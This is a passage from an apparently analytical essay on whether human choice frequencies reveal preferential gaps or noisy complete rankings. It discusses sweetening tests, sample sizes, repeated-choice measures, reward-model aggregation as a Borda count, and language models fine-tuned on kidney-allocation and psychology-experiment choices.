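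Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a theory of what makes comparisons difficult. For options with several features, they add up the size of the difference in value on each feature, whichever option it favours, and divide the overall difference in value by this total. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature, and falls towards 0 when large advantages on each side nearly cancel out.

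Suppose the egg has 100 units of monetary value and no sentimental value, while the album has 100 units of sentimental value and no monetary value. Adding a dollar gives the egg one more unit. The two eggs differ only by that unit, so their ratio is 1/1 = 1, however small the improvement is. The improved egg is also one unit better than the album overall, but their differences add up to 101 + 100 = 201, so the ratio is 1/201, or about 0.005. If the choice probability rises in a straight line from 0.5 at a ratio of 0 to 0.95 at a ratio of 1, the improved egg is chosen over the plain egg 95% of the time and over the album 50.2% of the time. So in this theory, a complete ranking can produce nearly the same choice frequencies as a gap, provided the sweetener is small.

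The theory also predicts real choices well. Shubatt and Yang tested it on three large sets of choices between two options, covering goods with several features, gambles, and payments at different times. When the ratio was low, people chose less consistently, made more errors and felt less certain. For goods with several features, inconsistency and errors were more than four times as common at the lowest ratios as at the highest. Their model captured 70% of the predictable variation in choices between such goods and over 90% for gambles and delayed payments. But these tests do not rule out gaps. In the choices between goods, the experimenters fixed the value of every good, so each choice had a right answer and participants had no conflict of taste to resolve.

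### What the frequencies settle

Frequencies near 0.50, 0.50 and 0.95 rule out indifference with uniform noise. They could come from a preferential gap in one person, a complete ranking where some comparisons are harder than others, or a group of people who each have a firm but different ranking.

In principle, exact frequencies could also rule out the second of these. If the egg and the album are equally valuable, the improved egg must be worth more than the album, so a complete ranking requires people to choose it over the album at least slightly more than half the time. Si gives an example in which the album wins 49% of the time against each egg and the improved egg beats the plain one 70% of the time. A model with a complete ranking and unrestricted comparison difficulty can produce these figures, but not if the album instead wins exactly 50% of the time against each egg. No finite number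 of choices could show that a frequency is exactly 50%.

Larger sweeteners would help somewhat to tell the two explanations apart. In the example based on Shubatt and Yang's theory, adding $50 to the egg raises its share against the album to 59%, and adding $100 raises it to 65%. Someone with a gap who picked at random inside it might choose the egg 50% of the time until the sweetener became large enough, then change abruptly. But if the edge of the gap moved with her mood, the egg's share would rise gradually too, and the explanations would again be hard to tell apart.

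A person whose frequencies are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.95 has a gap under the behavioural definition of preference, whichever explanation is right, because she still sometimes takes the album over the improved egg. An imitator that matches her frequencies has the same behavioural gap. The dispute is about what can be inferred about her from her choices, and it affects what a developer should do with the model.

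If she has a complete ranking that difficult comparisons obscure, a small majority over many choices shows which option is better for her, and a model that always chose that option would serve her better than one that copied her mistakes. Si points out that such mistakes may lose her a lot, because when a comparison is hard, she can choose almost evenly between options that differ greatly in value. But if she has no ranking, a model that always follows the small majority acts on a ranking she doesn't have. The developer can't tell from the frequencies which case applies.

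The same mathematical model of choice can describe people with different kinds of preferences. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that a large class of models in which each option has a value plus random noise also describes the choices of someone with incomplete preferences who picks among the options that no other option beats. When the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every option, the choices also fit someone with a complete ranking who sometimes experiments.

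### How many choices the test needs

The sweetening test depends on whether the dollar changes how often people take the egg over the album. Suppose the true share is 50% without the dollar and 55% with it. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when no difference exists. The number of independent choices needed for each pair is approximately

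n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The bracket in the middle measures how much the two shares vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference between the shares, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many choices.

The next table assumes that the egg and the album are equally valuable and that the improved egg beats the plain one 95% of the time. For different shares of choices in which the improved egg beats the album, it uses the formula with Φ to show how much harder that comparison must be than the one between the two eggs. The last column gives the number of choices per pair needed to distinguish that share from 50%.

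| A+ over B | Difficulty relative to A+ against A | Choices needed per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 time | 12 |
| 78% | 2.1 times | 42 |
| 60% | 6.5 times | 385 |
| 55% | 13 times | 1,560 |
| 51% | 66 times | 39,000 |

With a dozen choices per pair, a researcher can usually distinguish a gap from indifference with uniform noise. Ruling out unequal difficulty takes many more choices. With 1,560 per pair, a researcher can reliably detect the dollar's effect only if the harder comparison is no more than about 13 times as difficult as the easier one. The ratios in the experiments with rectangles and gambles were far lower than that, but Shubatt and Yang's theory allows ratios much higher than 13 when the sweetener is tiny.

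Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists. If 1,560 people chose between the album and each version of the egg, and exactly half took the egg each time, the 95% confidence interval for the dollar's effect would still run from about −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points. With 100 choices per pair, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more. These figures hold only if the choices are independent, and 1,560 answers from 40 people would provide less information than the same number from different people.

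Collecting enough choices is much easier with a language model than with people. A researcher can ask the model the same question thousands of times or, if they can inspect its internal numbers, read the probability directly from a single run, as Buchanan and Foster did. The shortage of human data is the limit. A researcher may know that a model chooses the improved egg over the album with probability 0.52 without having nearly enough human choices to tell whether people would choose it at the same rate.

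A small effect is also hard for a model to learn. If people take the improved egg 55% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the error adds only 0.005 to the average loss on that question. Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards 55%, and a model that appears to have copied a gap may instead have missed a small effect of the dollar.

### Which other records would help

Asking the same person the same question repeatedly shows whether that person's own choices split evenly. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants to choose between gambles and repeated each question three times. When other questions separated the repeats, 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repeats came one after another, and participants knew this in advance, 71% did.

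People changed their minds almost entirely on questions where neither gamble was clearly better. The gambles in these questions were not always the closest in value, and differences in calculated value did little to predict who would switch. This is evidence against a model that gives each gamble a single score with uniform noise, because that model predicts the most switching between the gambles closest in value. Hard comparisons and preferential gaps both fit the finding better.

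Agranov and Ortoleva argue that much of the switching was deliberate. If people switched only because their tastes changed or they misjudged the options, they should give the same answer when a question immediately repeats, assuming their tastes stay the same and they gather no new information in between. Most participants still switched on immediate repeats, and 79% of those who did said they had done so on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. A person can want a mixture of two gambles while having a complete ranking of gambles and mixtures, so deliberate switching does not by itself indicate a gap.

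Paying to randomise is stronger evidence against indifference. On some questions, Agranov and Ortoleva offered a coin flip between the two gambles for a small fee, and 29% of participants bought it at least once, again only on hard questions. An indifferent participant could have picked either gamble and saved the fee.

Agranov and Ortoleva's later experiment, reported in *Ranges of Randomization*, measured how far an option could improve before people stopped randomising. Students compared a gamble that paid $20 or nothing, with equal chances, with a sure amount that rose from row to row. In each row they could choose either option or set the odds of receiving each. On average they wanted to randomise for every sure amount between $5.30 and $11.90. Standard expected utility theory, in which people weigh each payoff by its probability, allows this in at most one row, where the person is exactly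 indifferent. The range resembles a gap that persists through repeated sweetenings. But Agranov and Ortoleva point out that people with complete preferences can give the same answers if they like mixtures for their own sake, and that formally separating the two explanations is difficult.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tried to separate a taste for mixtures from noisy preference. The experiment's 900 participants could first divide the odds between two gambles, then divided the odds again between one of the original gambles and the mixture they had made. People who liked the mixture for its own sake should put all or nearly all the weight on it, while people who preferred one gamble but chose noisily should lean the same way as before. Among the answers that mixed the two gambles, between 75% and 80% fitted noisy preference, and under 15% fitted a taste for mixtures.

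Participants who did not know what they preferred could skip a question and receive a substitute gamble that the experimenter had fixed but not revealed. They did so in 10% to 15% of cases. Adeney concludes that uncertainty about preferences contributes little to randomisation, and that people are usually better off with the option they choose most often than with a mixture. This is the strongest evidence here against treating randomisation as a sign of a gap. But the skip rate may understate how common gaps are, because someone who cannot rank two familiar gambles may still prefer either of them to an unknown third.

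The abstract of *Difficult Decisions* describes an experiment that suggests the opposite. Its mechanism bounds the choices that very general kinds of complete preferences can explain, so choices outside those bounds indicate that a person cannot rank the options. Most choices that did not fit the standard theory of choice under uncertainty also fell outside these wider bounds. Participants whose choices suggested incomplete preferences also tended to randomise deliberately. The two experiments used different tasks and different signs of indecision, so both results could hold.

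Response times show which comparisons people find hard, but not why. In a standard model of decision-making, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, which takes longer when the options are close in value. The gift-card experiment in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* fits this account, since people who took longer on average also chose less consistently. But a slow answer could come from a near-tie, a difficult comparison or a gap. Comparing response times across the sweetening test would help separate near-ties from the other two, because a near-tie should become quicker to decide once one option improves, while the others could stay slow.

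Deferral also has more than one explanation. McElfresh and colleagues, for example, modelled the coin flips in the kidney study on the assumption that everyone's preferences were complete. Deferral has a practical advantage for imitation training because people often put it into words, whereas ordinary text rarely records how long the writer took to choose or what they would have paid for a coin flip.

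## One undecided person or many decided people

A model that imitates many people can appear to have a preferential gap even if none of them has one. Suppose everyone in a large group has a complete ranking, and each person puts a firm dollar value on having the egg instead of the album. These values run evenly from −$100, for people who much prefer the album, to +$100, for people who much prefer the egg. If each person chooses once, half take the egg. Adding a dollar to the egg changes the choice only of people who preferred the album by less than a dollar, which is one person in 200. The share taking the egg therefore rises only from 50% to 50.5%, even though everyone would take the egg with the dollar over the plain egg.

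One person might instead have a gap $100 wide on each side. She always takes whichever item comes with more than $100, and otherwise picks at random. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change how often she takes it over the album, though she always prefers the egg with the dollar to the plain egg. By the earlier sample-size formula, a researcher would need about 157,000 choices per pair to tell the group's 50.5% from her 50%. Predicting 50% for the group adds only 0.00005 to a model's average loss on that question, so training hardly corrects the error.

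With $50 added to the egg, 75% of the group take it, while the undecided person still takes it half the time. But if she picks a valuation at random between −$100 and +$100 for each choice, she also takes the egg 75% of the time, and her records match the group's at every sweetener. A model trained on either set of records, with no information about who made each choice, will have a gap under the behavioural definition.

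### What repeated choices reveal

Asking everyone the same question twice separates the two cases. The undecided person changes her answer half the time. Each member of the group gives the same answer both times, although two different members disagree half the time.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a measure of lasting disagreement, τ:

τ = 2 × (D_different − D_same).

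D_different is the chance that two answers from different people disagree, and D_same is the chance that two answers from the same person disagree. τ is 2 × (D_different − D_same), which is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1 for the decided group and 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for a population of people who all choose at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an even split in anonymous forced choices is compatible with any value of τ from 0 to 1, so no analysis of such data can recover τ.

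Repeating a question does not by itself show whether someone who changes her answer is undecided or careless. To distinguish the two, people need the option of not choosing. Even then, Saravanan and colleagues can measure only the total share of non-choices, which includes ties and refusals as well as gaps, so the sweetening test is still necessary. Their method also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, so an undecided person who remembers her first answer and repeats it for consistency would look decided.

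Human data show both indecision within people and lasting disagreement between them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over up to ten sessions in two weeks. On one repeated question, 52.9% of answers favoured one patient and 47.1% the other, but participants gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time on average. The average and spread of these figures imply that two answers from the same person would disagree roughly 20% of the time, compared with 50% for answers from two different people. That puts τ at about 0.6, so more than half of the variation in this nearly even split came from lasting differences between people.

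Some participants were much less decided than others. On the controversial cases, individuals gave their usual answer between 50% and 100% of the time. Someone who answered by flipping a fair coin 20 times would score about 59% on average, because the measure counts whichever patient she picked more often. The people near the bottom of the range might have had gaps, or they might have valued the two patients almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were less stable when the two patients scored similarly by the priorities the person showed in other choices. They did not repeat the questions with one patient slightly improved, which could have distinguished gaps from near-ties.

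A model can use repeated choices only if something connects them. An identity label on each choice does this directly, but context can do it too. If someone writes that she has never liked jewellery and then chooses between the egg and the album, the model can predict her choice better than from the question alone. Ordinary text often contains such clues, so a model may predict the choice of a particular page's writer quite confidently even when it gives roughly even odds for people in general.

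### A test based on a person's history

This suggests a way to test whether a model's 50% reflects one undecided person or many decided people. A researcher shows the model some of one person's past choices and asks it to predict her next one. As the model sees more of her choices, its prediction should move towards her usual choice if she is decided, and stay near 50% if she has a preferential gap.

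The table shows what an ideal imitator would predict for a repeated choice between the egg and the album. Decided people take their favourite 90% of the time, and undecided people take each option half the time. In the first population, half the people favour the egg and half favour the album. In the second, a third favour the egg, a third favour the album and a third are undecided.

| Past choices shown | Chance of egg next, everyone decided | Chance of egg next, one third undecided |
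|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 egg | 82% | 71% |
| 6 eggs, 4 albums | 89% | 52% |
| 9 eggs, 1 album | 90% | 89% |

After a person has chosen the egg six times and the album four times, a model trained only on decided people treats her as someone who prefers the egg and made four mistakes, while a model trained on the mixed population treats her as probably undecided. The test can therefore show whether a model has learned that undecided people exist, which can't be determined from its first prediction of 50%.

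Other histories of choices can also distinguish an undecided person from a decided one. A decided person who takes the album over the egg plus $40 must also prefer the album to the egg alone. An undecided person might take the album over the egg plus $40 on Monday and the egg over the album plus $40 on Tuesday, which a decided person would do only by mistake.

Some evidence supports the first half of the test. In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), a language model's choices generally matched a customer's better when the prompt included more of that customer's past choices. Showing the same set of choices for every customer helped less. However, an attempt to model individuals from a few examples of their kidney choices failed, so examples of a person's own choices don't always help.

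The closest evidence for the second half comes from *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions of choosing which patient should get a kidney. They trained separate small neural networks on each person's answers. For one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and estimated priorities both varied than for people who were stable in both. This fits the prediction that more data will not make an undecided person predictable. But many of the least stable people were also changing how much weight they gave to different facts about the patients, which would cause errors even if they were decided each time.

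A smaller group of 55 people is more informative because their answers to repeated questions varied while their estimated priorities stayed fairly constant, as one would expect of someone with a lasting gap. The networks' error rate for them was roughly 5 points higher than for the stable group. Keswani and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. It did worse than the personal networks for every group, and its error rates for the most and least stable people differed by only 5 points. A pooled model is uncertain about decided people too, because its input doesn't identify whose choice it is predicting. GPT-2 also differs from the personal networks in design, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

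A prediction that stays near 50% can also mean that the model uses people's histories poorly. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), adding more raw records did not steadily improve predictions of what would persuade a person, and sometimes made them worse. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests predictions of real users' decisions, found that a modest history gave much of the benefit and that very long histories could increase errors.

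Some models also misjudge simple random sequences. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that language models started with biased expectations about a coin but updated them roughly correctly as they saw flips. *BayesBench* (2026) found larger errors. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to the middle, while larger models frequently became too confident. On the history test, a small model's predictions might therefore suggest that everyone has gaps, and a large model's that nobody does. A researcher can check for this by including histories from simulated people whose choice probabilities are fixed in advance.

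The average prediction can mislead too. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), six models had to choose between two options ten times in a row, taking each with probability one half. When they could see their earlier choices, five of them came close to an even split, but they did so by switching options on 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. All 48 sequences from one model, Gemma 4, contained exactly five of each option. Ten flips of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time. The history test should therefore check whether earlier choices predict the next one, as well as whether the choices balance overall.

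### When a group prefers only what everyone prefers

Under the unanimity rule, a group prefers X to Y only if every member does. The group with valuations from −$100 to +$100 has no preference between the egg and the album, because its members disagree. It still has none when the egg comes with a dollar, but it prefers the egg with the dollar to the plain egg. So a group can have a preferential gap even though each member has a complete ranking.

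Conversely, for any finite set of options, an ordering that has gaps but is otherwise consistent is the same as the unanimous preferences of some committee whose members all have complete rankings. In Bewley's model of gambling, for instance, the committee members are the different probabilities that one person considers possible. *Why Not Subagents?* applies this to financial markets. Each trader may have complete preferences, but the market as a whole does not, because where it ends up depends on where it started.

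The rule also applies to an ideal imitator of decided people, one that picks options in the same proportions as the group. Such an imitator picks X over Y every time only if everyone in the group prefers X, so its preferences under the behavioural definition are the ones the group holds unanimously.

Requiring unanimity is too strict for real data, since one careless click can create a gap. Counting 95% agreement as a preference solves this, and narrows the gap in the example from $100 to $90 on each side. But it allows circular preferences when there are at least 20 options. If 20 equally common rankings each start at a different point in the same circular list, every option ranks above the next one in 19 of the 20 rankings, and the last option also ranks above the first in 19 of them.

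An imitator also behaves differently from a committee when it makes several choices in a row. A committee that trades only when all its members agree would not swap the egg and the dollar for the album. An imitator that makes each choice like a newly drawn member would make that swap 49.5% of the time, and would then swap the album for the plain egg half the time. About one time in four, it would end up with the egg but not the dollar, which every member considers worse than having both.

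Whether a model of a population should count as having gaps therefore depends on its use. For a survey researcher who wants to know how a group would answer, a 50% prediction is correct, but it isn't evidence that any respondent is undecided. For an assistant acting on behalf of one user, the same prediction may only reflect missing information about her, which the assistant could get by asking. The model has a gap of its own, in the demanding sense, only if the split remains once the context makes clear whose choice the model is making. A model that adopted one member's ranking at the start of each conversation and kept to it would look undecided only when its choices were compared across conversations.

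### Several orderings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* examines whether a single language model's choices look like those of a divided group. The researchers gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. In each task, the models had to pick one item from each of the 1,225 possible pairs, with every pair presented in both orders and in four wordings.

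The choices contained inconsistencies that a single score per item with uniform noise could not explain, even within one wording and one order. The researchers then fitted a mixture model that, for each choice, picks one of up to five orderings of the items at random and follows it with some noise, including occasional random choices. They hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

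On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings, which gives less weight to rarely used orderings, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was 2.6 for human answers to the same dilemmas. The most common human ordering, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored protecting law-abiding people of high status, and a third had the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, and showed no sign of the other two, so the model appears to reflect only the largest human group. Some other models had more orderings than the human data did.

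Needing several orderings to explain a model's choices doesn't necessarily mean the model inherited human disagreement. Four of the seven models also needed more than one ordering for their choices between cities, where there is a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. The researchers call this structured confusion.

Multiple orderings also do not explain all of the inconsistency. When the wording and order were fixed, Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas fit a single scale less well than GPT-OSS 20B's, even though the analysis estimated one ordering for Gemma 4 31B and almost four for GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers also note that they cannot separate multiple orderings from noise that affects related items together. The study shows that a model's choices can resemble those of a divided group, but it does not test for preferential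 gaps, because none of the tasks included a slightly improved copy of an item and the analysis dropped human answers that neither joke was funnier.

### How one score per option ranks a divided group

Developers often combine comparisons from many people into a single reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering. They prove that when hidden context is present, the standard method, which fits a Bradley–Terry score to each option, ranks options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other options in the set.

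To see how this affects a gap, suppose the divided group chooses between pairs drawn from the egg, the album and the egg with a dollar, and each pair appears equally often in the data.

| Comparison | Group's choices | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Egg and a dollar over album | 50.5% | 68% |
| Album over egg | 50% | 68% |
| Egg and a dollar over egg | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores put the egg with the dollar first, the album second and the plain egg last. Only one person in 200 has that ranking. The plain egg comes last because it loses every comparison with the egg with the dollar, which also lowers its score relative to the album. If the data instead contained a slightly worse egg, the plain egg would rank above the album. So the reward model's preference between the egg and the album depends on which other eggs are in the data.

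This method preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers the egg with the dollar to the plain egg, the improved egg beats everything that the plain egg beats, so its Borda count must be higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the same theorem to analyse pairs on which all hidden contexts agree. When contexts disagree about a pair, the unanimity rule would leave it unranked, but a Borda count ranks it unless the two options have equal counts. A model that only imitates choices can also leave such pairs unranked, but later training against the reward model can amplify the preference for whichever option ranked higher.

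The ranking can also give too little weight to a minority with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although they matter far more to the students who need them. Such comparisons don't show how much each person cares, so no method can always use them to rank answers correctly by average benefit.

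They address this by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each output. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The visible text explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in the separate halves but only 0.53 in the combined data, so the method detected the hidden disagreement without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. A wide range of scores still does not show whether people disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

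Later work has developed the comparison with voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes preference training as an implicit election and points out that a Borda count can pass over an option that would beat every other one head-to-head. An earlier proof showed that one comparison per user is not enough to rank options by average benefit, however many users there are. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that a modest number of repeats per user is enough if each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, and that this number grows only logarithmically as the options get closer in value. This assumes that every user has a complete ranking, so the method would assign scores to undecided people too. Even modest repetition is uncommon in practice. An early release of data from Chatbot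 Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

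## What models fine-tuned on human choices reproduce

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. When those examples are people's recorded choices, researchers can compare the model's answers directly with human ones. The closest direct evidence on indecision builds on the kidney cases of McElfresh and colleagues. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave such cases to well-known language models, then trained four open-weight models on the human answers.

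### The models before fine-tuning

In the first experiment, models had to choose one patient from each of 14 pairs, in which the patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependent children. Each model went through the pairs 60 times at a temperature of one. Dickerson and colleagues report that eight models departed from their own most common answer between 0.24% of the time (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19% of the time (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The human participants departed from their majority's answer 17.31% of the time.

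This measures how consistent each model was, but a consistent model can still disagree with people. In one pair, both patients were 32 and did not drink, but one had one child and the other had two. Most people favour the patient with more dependents. GPT-4o gave the kidney to the parent of two every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave it to the parent of one in 92% of runs.

The human figure comes from many people who answered once each, so it includes disagreement between people who were each quite sure. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a deployed system is a single model that many users query. The models did not reproduce the group's choice frequencies, but they may not have been more decided than one person who answers the same question 60 times.

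These models were also finished chatbots, trained further after the imitation stage. They may never have learned the human spread of answers, or later training may have removed it. When Dickerson and colleagues added a coin flip as a third answer, the models rarely chose it, whatever the wording. The four models that they went on to fine-tune never chose it.

### Training on 3,960 human choices

The training data came from the 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' second study, who each judged 40 pairs with the coin available, and from another 132 who judged the same pairs without it. Dickerson and colleagues trained on the two datasets separately. In each, they used every person's first 30 answers for training, 3,960 examples in total, and the last ten for testing. Each example described the two patients in words, and the model learned to predict the person's answer as the next tokens.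 They trained with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones.

The table shows how often each model's answer matched the person's on the test cases. The last two rows show results for simple programs trained only on these data.

| Model | Coin available, before | Coin available, after | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after |
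|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.91% | 57.35% | 54.32% | 69.32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.91% | 59.39% | 56.89% | 73.64% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 45.23% | 65.83% | 58.03% | 76.67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.36% | 56.39% | 56.06% | 72.12% |
| Small neural network | – | 66.56% | – | 76.58% |
| Decision tree | – | 64.40% | – | 77.56% |

Every model improved substantially, though the largest did no better than the smallest when the coin was available. Qwen 3 14B, the best of the four, matched the small neural network, with any difference small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's earlier training on text therefore gave it no visible advantage over a network trained only on kidney cases.

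Models trained on the data with coin flips also flipped coins in a substantial share of cases, but often not in the same cases as the people they were imitating. In more than 60% of the cases where the models flipped, the person had chosen a patient, and the models chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models failed to learn the subtler parts of human preference and remain badly calibrated about when to be undecided.

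### How many coin flips a perfect copy would miss

Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well any imitator could do. Suppose people flip the coin in 20% of cases, whatever the patients are like. A perfect copy also flips 20% of the time, but its flips match a given person's only by chance. So it chooses a patient in 80% of the cases where the person flipped, and 80% of its own flips fall where the person chose a patient. By these two measures it looks worse than the limits reported for the fine-tuned models, even though its choice frequencies are exactly right.

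The papers do not report how often people flipped the coin in this dataset, but their other results allow two estimates. The first uses the models before fine-tuning, which never flipped, so every human flip counted as an error for them. Qwen's accuracy was 58.03% without the coin and 45.23% with it. If Qwen was still 58.03% accurate in the cases where people chose a patient, people flipped in about 1 − 45.23/58.03 = 22% of cases. The same calculation gives between 19% and 26% for the other three models.

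The second estimate uses a baseline from McElfresh and colleagues that flips the coin at a fixed rate q and otherwise picks a patient at random. If q matches the human rate, its average logarithmic penalty is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/2).

McElfresh and colleagues fitted this baseline to 100 people and found a penalty of 1.07, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 22%. A rate of 45% gives the same penalty but contradicts the first estimate. If their sample left out the 26 people who never flipped, the rate among all 132 would be about 18%. So people flipped in roughly a fifth of cases, and the example of 20% is realistic.

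A good imitator should still do better than one whose choices don't depend on the patients, because people flip the coin more often for some pairs than for others. McElfresh and colleagues' pilot study shows how much this could help. In it, 62 people judged the same 15 pairs with the option to flip a coin. They flipped 29.6% of the time overall, but the number who flipped ranged from 7 to 35 depending on the pair. The next table compares three hypothetical imitators with a member of that group.

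| Imitator | Human flips missed | Own flips misplaced | Answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips at the average rate for every pair | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Draws each answer at the human frequency for that pair | 65% | 65% | 53% |
| Always gives the most common human answer for that pair | 87% | 44% | 64% |

The perfect copy, shown in the middle row, still misses about two thirds of human flips. People match one another no better. When one participant flips for a pair, another participant drawn at random flips for the same pair only 34% of the time.

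The imitator in the bottom row has the highest accuracy of the three, although it flips the coin for just one pair out of 15. A model therefore scores higher on accuracy when it drops most of the indecision in its data. Someone who picked the most accurate imitator to copy human judgement would get the one furthest from human choice frequencies.

This may also affect how to interpret Qwen's score. A small classifier network normally outputs its most probable answer, and Qwen was about as accurate as the network. Qwen may also have been giving mostly its most probable answers, either because its probabilities heavily favored one answer or because of how the researchers sampled its outputs. They don't report the temperature for the fine-tuned models.

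Suppose the fine-tuned models were exactly at the reported limits, missing 75% of human flips and misplacing 60% of their own. Shared flips would then be 25% of the human flips and 40% of the models' flips, so the models would have flipped about 0.63 times as often as people (25/40). If people flipped in 20% of cases, the models flipped in 12.5%. A model that flipped at that rate regardless of the patients would miss 87.5% of human flips and misplace 80% of its own. The fine-tuned models would therefore do clearly better than chance, though they would flip too rarely.

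But the published figures are only lower limits. A model that misplaced 85% of its flips would also count as "over 60%", and would do worse than blind flipping. A reasonably good copy would be expected to produce these results, but they don't prove that the models were good copies. They also don't support Dickerson and colleagues' conclusion that the models failed to learn when people are undecided.

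A better check would test the models' probabilities, for example by collecting all the test cases in which a model gives the coin a probability of about 30% and seeing whether people flipped in about 30% of them. Grouping cases is necessary because only one person judged each pair with the coin available, so the data contain no human frequency for any single pair. McElfresh and colleagues did score probabilities. A small network trained on answers from 100 people had an average penalty of 0.77 on new answers, compared with 1.07 for the fixed-rate baseline. The patients' details evidently help predict people's answers, although this score covers the choice of patient as well as the coin flips.

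### What the model is not told about the person

Some of the missed flips reflect missing information, because the training examples describe the patients but do not identify who is answering. Of the 132 people, 26 never flipped, and a model that cannot identify them has to give each of them some chance of flipping. When Dickerson and colleagues trained a separate small network for each person on 20 of that person's answers, the networks predicted the person's other answers with 76.09% accuracy, compared with 66.56% for the network trained on everyone's answers together. The two figures come from different splits of the data, so the difference of about ten points is only a rough measure of how much training on one person's answers improves accuracy.

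Chatbots that had not been fine-tuned made little use of the same information. Dickerson and colleagues put 20 of a person's past decisions in the prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. With the coin available, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 47.23% to 54.32%, the largest gain of the eight models. GPT-4o fell from 47.51% to 44.48%, and DeepSeek-V3 also got worse. A small network trained on the same 20 decisions scored far higher than the best of these results.

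### Ten million choices from psychology experiments

A model can learn to use a person's earlier choices if its training data include them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur this way in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They described 160 psychology experiments in plain text and listed every choice each participant made, in order. The dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model released in 2024. Training penalized only errors in predicting the human choices, so it did not teach the model to predict the experimenters' instructions.

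Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average logarithmic penalty on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for psychological models specialised for each task. A penalty of 0.44 means the model typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, and 0.58 means 56%. Unlike accuracy, this measure is best when a model's probabilities match human choice frequencies. But because it is an average, a model can lower it by predicting easy choices more confidently while still getting the hard ones wrong.

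The researchers also ran Centaur through whole experiments, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In one task, participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines, balancing trying out each machine against using the one that seems better. Centaur's simulated participants earned an average of 54.12 points (standard deviation 2.89) and people earned 52.78 (standard deviation 2.90), so the simulated scores varied about as much as the real ones.

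A second simulation bears on whether Centaur behaves like one undecided person or many decided people. In the two-step task, some people repeat whatever last earned a reward, others plan ahead using what they know about the task, and others do some of both. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same range, including both extremes. A model that imitated only the average participant would have used the same mixed strategy every time. Centaur instead seems to settle into one strategy during a run, as its own earlier choices accumulate in the prompt. Such a model could choose consistently between the egg and the album within each run, and look undecided only when a researcher compared separate runs.

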